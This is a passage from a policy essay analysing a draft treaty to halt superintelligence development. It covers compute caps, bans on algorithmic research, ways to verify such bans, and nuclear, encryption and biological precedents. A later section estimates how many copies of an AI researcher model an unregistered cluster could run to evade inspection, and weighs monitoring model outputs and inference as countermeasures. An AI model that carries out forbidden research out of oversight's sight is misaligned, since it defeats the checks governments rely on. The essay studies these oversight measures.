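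One reply is that AI would still be less advanced than without a cap. If both trends had continued, effective compute would have grown about 760,000-fold in those five years. This rebuts the claim that a cap achieves nothing, but it doesn't address the concern about speed, because two years of progress in a single training run would give developers and governments much less time to notice problems than the same progress spread over many models.

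The jump also depends on having enough chips. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days would take about 117,000 H100s running at half their peak speed. If a treaty had stopped chip production and old chips had worn out, companies would need time to rebuild that capacity. But owners would keep their chips under Scher's draft, so a large stock might be ready when the cap ended. Some of the new methods would probably fail in their first large runs, which would make the jump smaller or slower.

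Governments could also raise the cap gradually. If they raised it tenfold every six months, the cap would go from 10²⁴ FLOP to the compute used for Grok 4 in about 16 months, and governments could test the new models at each stage. A gradual increase requires an orderly end to the agreement. If the agreement collapsed in a dispute, each government would have reason to start its largest possible run immediately, because its rivals would also have several years of untried methods.

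## Limiting the research itself

A cap on training compute leaves researchers free to look for methods that get more from each operation. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some of that research too, although they admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". In *The Closing Window*, Barnett also concludes that governments would probably need some research limits to hold AI back for more than a few months. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could regain a lost ability to monitor chips.

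### Why a cap might not be enough

Scher and colleagues worry first that steady algorithmic progress would force inspectors to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually consumer computers. They consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

A single large advance could weaken the agreement with much less warning than gradual progress would. One estimate is that the Transformer reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. If the parties reviewed the cap once a year, an advance of that size could leave the cap far too high for months.

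They also want to cover AI that does not use deep learning, the approach based on large neural networks. Other approaches, such as systems modelled on the brain, would probably need much less compute, so a cap might not stop them.

The evidence for steady algorithmic progress is good, although a compute cap might slow it. The case for restricting research on alternatives to deep learning is more speculative, since none has come close to current language models. This research would also be especially hard to police, because a few people with ordinary computers could do it.

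### What Articles VIII and IX would restrict

Article VIII of the draft covers research that would "materially advance" AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- distributed training outside monitored sites, and methods designed to get around the compute thresholds
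- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would sort the restricted research into two categories. Researchers could continue "controlled" research under monitoring, but it would be illegal to conduct, fund, host, teach or publish "prohibited" research. The division would answer researchers' questions and adjust the boundaries, under the same emergency and veto rules that apply to the compute thresholds.

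Under Article IX, each state would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report forbidden results found by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

### How an approved-method list could reveal forbidden work

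The draft's list of approved methods for monitored training runs could also expose secret research. If a secret group found a better training method on a small cluster and then tried to use it in a large run at a registered data centre, inspectors would see an unapproved technique in the code, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. The list would therefore make secret discoveries less useful even if inspectors never found out who made them.

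A group with its own hidden data centre could avoid this check, and so could anyone who needed only small experiments. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed could complete about 25 runs a year, each using just under 10²² FLOP, without registration or approval. Two-thirds of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took no more than 10²² FLOP in total, though some of them needed more than 16 chips. Article VIII could still make such research illegal, but nobody would routinely review it.

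Checking the code would also miss improvements in the training data. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data a developer used, but these are not ready. The technical body could instead test the finished models and investigate any that were unexpectedly capable.

### Which methods could detect secret research

Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 methods for verifying a research ban or making it easier to keep. It considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, an established AI company, and independent researchers with few resources.

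Research leaves more traces as it grows. Testing a method at large scale takes many chips and a lot of electricity. Researchers also keep records of their experiments, which a search might find, and financial records can reveal hiring or chip rentals. Some people who opposed the ban might publish their results. But a few people who discussed ideas in private and tested them on eight H100s would leave very little for inspectors to detect.

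Scher ranks the methods by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks, but does not estimate how likely each is to work. The table summarises his comments on nine of them.

| Method | What it might find | Scher's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Secret projects | Easy to introduce and probably among the most effective |
| Intelligence gathering | Secret projects | Well established, but AI research is harder to detect than weapons programmes |
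| Interviews with researchers | Forbidden work since the ban | Easy to introduce |
| Lie detectors | False answers in interviews | Unproven; useful mainly as a reason to investigate further |
| Signed statements from several employees | Violations at declared companies | Cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent violator |
| Automated review of a company's code | New methods at declared companies | Among the best options, if inspectors can trust the reviewing AI and ensure that it sees all the code |
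| Review of training on monitored chips | Methods developed in secret | Especially valuable, but misses hidden data centres |
| Tests of finished models | Unexplained gains in capability | Can justify an investigation but cannot prove a violation |
| Monitoring of inference | AI systems doing forbidden research | Must cover almost every relevant cluster |

Scher remains uncertain how easy verification would be. Ten months earlier, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) called verification one of the weak points in the institute's plan.

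Even weak verification could help if most people obeyed the law. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce the total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, methods would improve about 1.12× a year at 10% of the effort, instead of 3×. Training a model like Grok 4 under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then become possible after about 57 years instead of 5.7. If the speed of research instead varied with the square root of effort, methods would improve about 1.4× a year and the wait would be about 18 years.

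Both waits are much longer than the one under a cap alone, so a ban might be worthwhile even if a tenth of the research continued. But that tenth would probably include secret government projects, which would have the most money and the best protection from inspectors. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site at short notice only if the Executive Council agreed by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site.

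### Whether inspectors could watch the researchers

Scher and colleagues think verification is feasible partly because few people can do this research. They added up the contributors named in reports on six leading models and got 2,708. After allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier development. Wider definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

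In the later verification paper, Scher puts the relevant group at thousands to tens of thousands of people. About 90 inspectors, each interviewing one person per working day, could interview 20,000 people once a year. That is practical, but it would work less well if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate.

The estimate is useful only while people do most of the research. Suppose a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters could do useful AI research. It needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to generate a token. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed could in theory generate about 107,000 tokens a second, enough for some 2,000 copies generating 50 tokens a second each. Memory limits would reduce that number, perhaps to a few hundred. An unregistered cluster could then run as many copies as there are people thought critical to frontier development today.

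Once AI could do the research, a violator with suitable AI systems would need only compute. Inspectors would then learn little from counting human experts and would have to monitor chips. Scher suggests allowing monitored chips to run only approved models, or scanning model outputs for signs of forbidden research. To keep new models from becoming good at AI research, an agreement might limit code to 5% of their training data and set a maximum score on tests of research ability.

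These measures would do little about capable models that had already spread to unmonitored chips. But if research needs large experiments, a shortage of chips would still slow the AI researchers down. Monitoring AI systems also raises fewer privacy objections than monitoring people.

There may be little time left to limit AI research. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. By June 2026, Scher expected that AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect.

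### Nuclear secrets and encryption

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before governments did. In 1940 Leo Szilard and other scientists withheld papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), one of the most important showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made an error when they measured graphite, so they rejected it and relied on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Withholding the graphite result may have delayed Germany, even though much of the science behind the bomb was already public.

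The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear secrecy compulsory. Information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified as soon as anyone produces it, even outside government, unless officials decide to release it. Violators face fines or prison, but officials often deal with leaks internally because a trial could reveal more secrets.

Leaks happened anyway. In 2008 American authorities arrested Ben-Ami Kadish on charges of acting as an agent for Israel. He had shared roughly 150 documents, some containing restricted nuclear weapons data. In 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information.

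No private group is known to have a nuclear weapon. Secrecy may have helped, but the difficulty of obtaining weapons-grade uranium or plutonium probably mattered more. A group with a leaked bomb design would still need that material, whereas a leaked training method reduces the amount of hardware a violator needs. AI secrets would therefore have to be kept more reliably than nuclear ones to provide the same protection.

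Encryption is a closer comparison, because it also consists of algorithms that people can copy and test on ordinary computers. Until 1996 the United States regulated encryption exports as military products, and the government has placed hundreds of secrecy orders on related patents. Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic project, challenged the export rules and won in the lower courts. The government withdrew before the Supreme Court could rule, so the case set no binding national precedent.

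### Limits on biological research

At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed to voluntary limits on research that combined DNA from different organisms. They ruled out some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly infectious organisms. In 2014 the United States paused funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which can make viruses more dangerous. Scher points out in his talk that the government paused only its own funding and did not ban the research. A similar pause would have less effect on AI, because private companies pay for most frontier research.

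The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development of biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined but secretly ran a large weapons programme. Western governments learned much of what they knew about it from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989. His case supports Scher's emphasis on whistleblowers but also shows that a state can hide a large research programme for more than a decade.

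The Chemical Weapons Convention has much stronger checks. Inspectors may interview staff, and any member can request a short-notice inspection that the host country cannot refuse, though no member has ever requested one.

### Objections and replies

In the United States, a ban on publishing AI research would probably conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. Courts presume that the government may not stop a publication in advance unless it shows that publishing would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In the Progressive case, the government could point to the known power of hydrogen bombs, but Mark and Scher note that nobody has demonstrated comparable destruction by AI.

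They think the courts would accept a licensing system for AI models more readily if it had clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal. Training algorithms probably count as protected speech, but model weights probably do not. The government might therefore find it easier to control large training runs than to stop someone from publishing a better method. Article VIII, which forbids publishing and teaching prohibited research, would be more vulnerable in court than the compute cap.

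A ban on the research would also sacrifice its benefits. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones. This answers only part of the objection, because a more efficient training method would make medical models cheaper to train, and a more efficient chip would save electricity in data centres.

The boundaries of the ban are vague too. The draft does not say how large an improvement must be to count as "significant" or "dramatic", although its authors favour numerical limits on training partly because numbers prevent disputes over wording. It is unclear, for example, whether research on techniques like FlashAttention, which saves time rather than operations, would be illegal. The authors expect the Research Controls division to settle such questions, as an American agency does for nuclear secrets. That could work for finished methods,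 but researchers often cannot predict where an idea will lead. Registering their plans in advance would at least keep them from breaking the law by accident.

Monitoring of researchers could easily become oppressive. Scher's options include software that records what researchers do on their work computers and secure offices where they may not bring personal devices. He acknowledges that governments could use such powers for political repression. Automated systems could reduce the intrusion by checking most material and passing only suspicious cases to human inspectors.

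Scher and colleagues also argue that uncontrolled AI development poses a greater threat to freedom, because it could give perhaps one to ten people control of superintelligence. This reply will persuade only those who think such an outcome is likely. Others could reasonably object to immediate surveillance to prevent a danger that may never arise.

The most awkward objection is that the limits could restrict safety research. The halt is supposed to give researchers time to learn how to make advanced AI safe, but methods for making models safer can also make them more capable. Reinforcement learning from human ratings, for example, helps models follow people's intentions and makes them much more useful. Article VIII does not list safety research among its exemptions, but the Research Controls division could class it as controlled rather than prohibited, and the technical body can permit larger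 training runs for safety evaluations.

These provisions allow some safety work to continue, but a new safety technique that changed how models learn would need approval before anyone could test it in a monitored run. Slow approvals would prolong the halt, but a blanket exemption for safety work would let a laboratory pursue efficiency research by describing it as safety work.

### Milder options

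Governments could restrict publication without banning the research. Laboratories would submit papers on sensitive topics for review, and officials would hold back those that described large efficiency gains. This would slow the spread of new methods, especially from universities and companies that publish openly, but would have little effect on discoveries that companies already keep secret. It would also make verification harder, because inspectors would learn less about a country's research from its papers. In the United States, compulsory review would face the same constitutional difficulties as a ban on publication.

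Tighter security would stop some methods from reaching secret projects through leaks or theft. Scher estimates that researchers with only public methods might be several months behind the frontier. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a six-month delay means they need about 1.7 times as much compute, and at 10× a year about 3.2 times as much. That is a modest handicap for a government with thousands of hidden chips. The secrets are also hard to protect, because an important method may be simple enough for an employee to remember.

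Another option is to limit the total compute laboratories use for experiments. Inspectors could add up the operations in declared jobs without judging the ideas behind them, which would avoid much of the dispute over speech and boundaries. The limit would also apply to AI researchers. If each improvement needs more experiments than the last, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their slowdown model, freezing experimental compute would slow progress more each year.

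The limit would not reach small hidden clusters, which would have been enough to develop about half of Barnett's innovations. Governments would also have to stop laboratories from splitting up to get larger allowances. If 1,000 organisations could each use 10²² FLOP a month, together they could use 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. A national cap, divided among licensed laboratories, would prevent this. But it would also restrict medical and safety experiments, and exempting them would again require officials to judge the purpose of each experiment.
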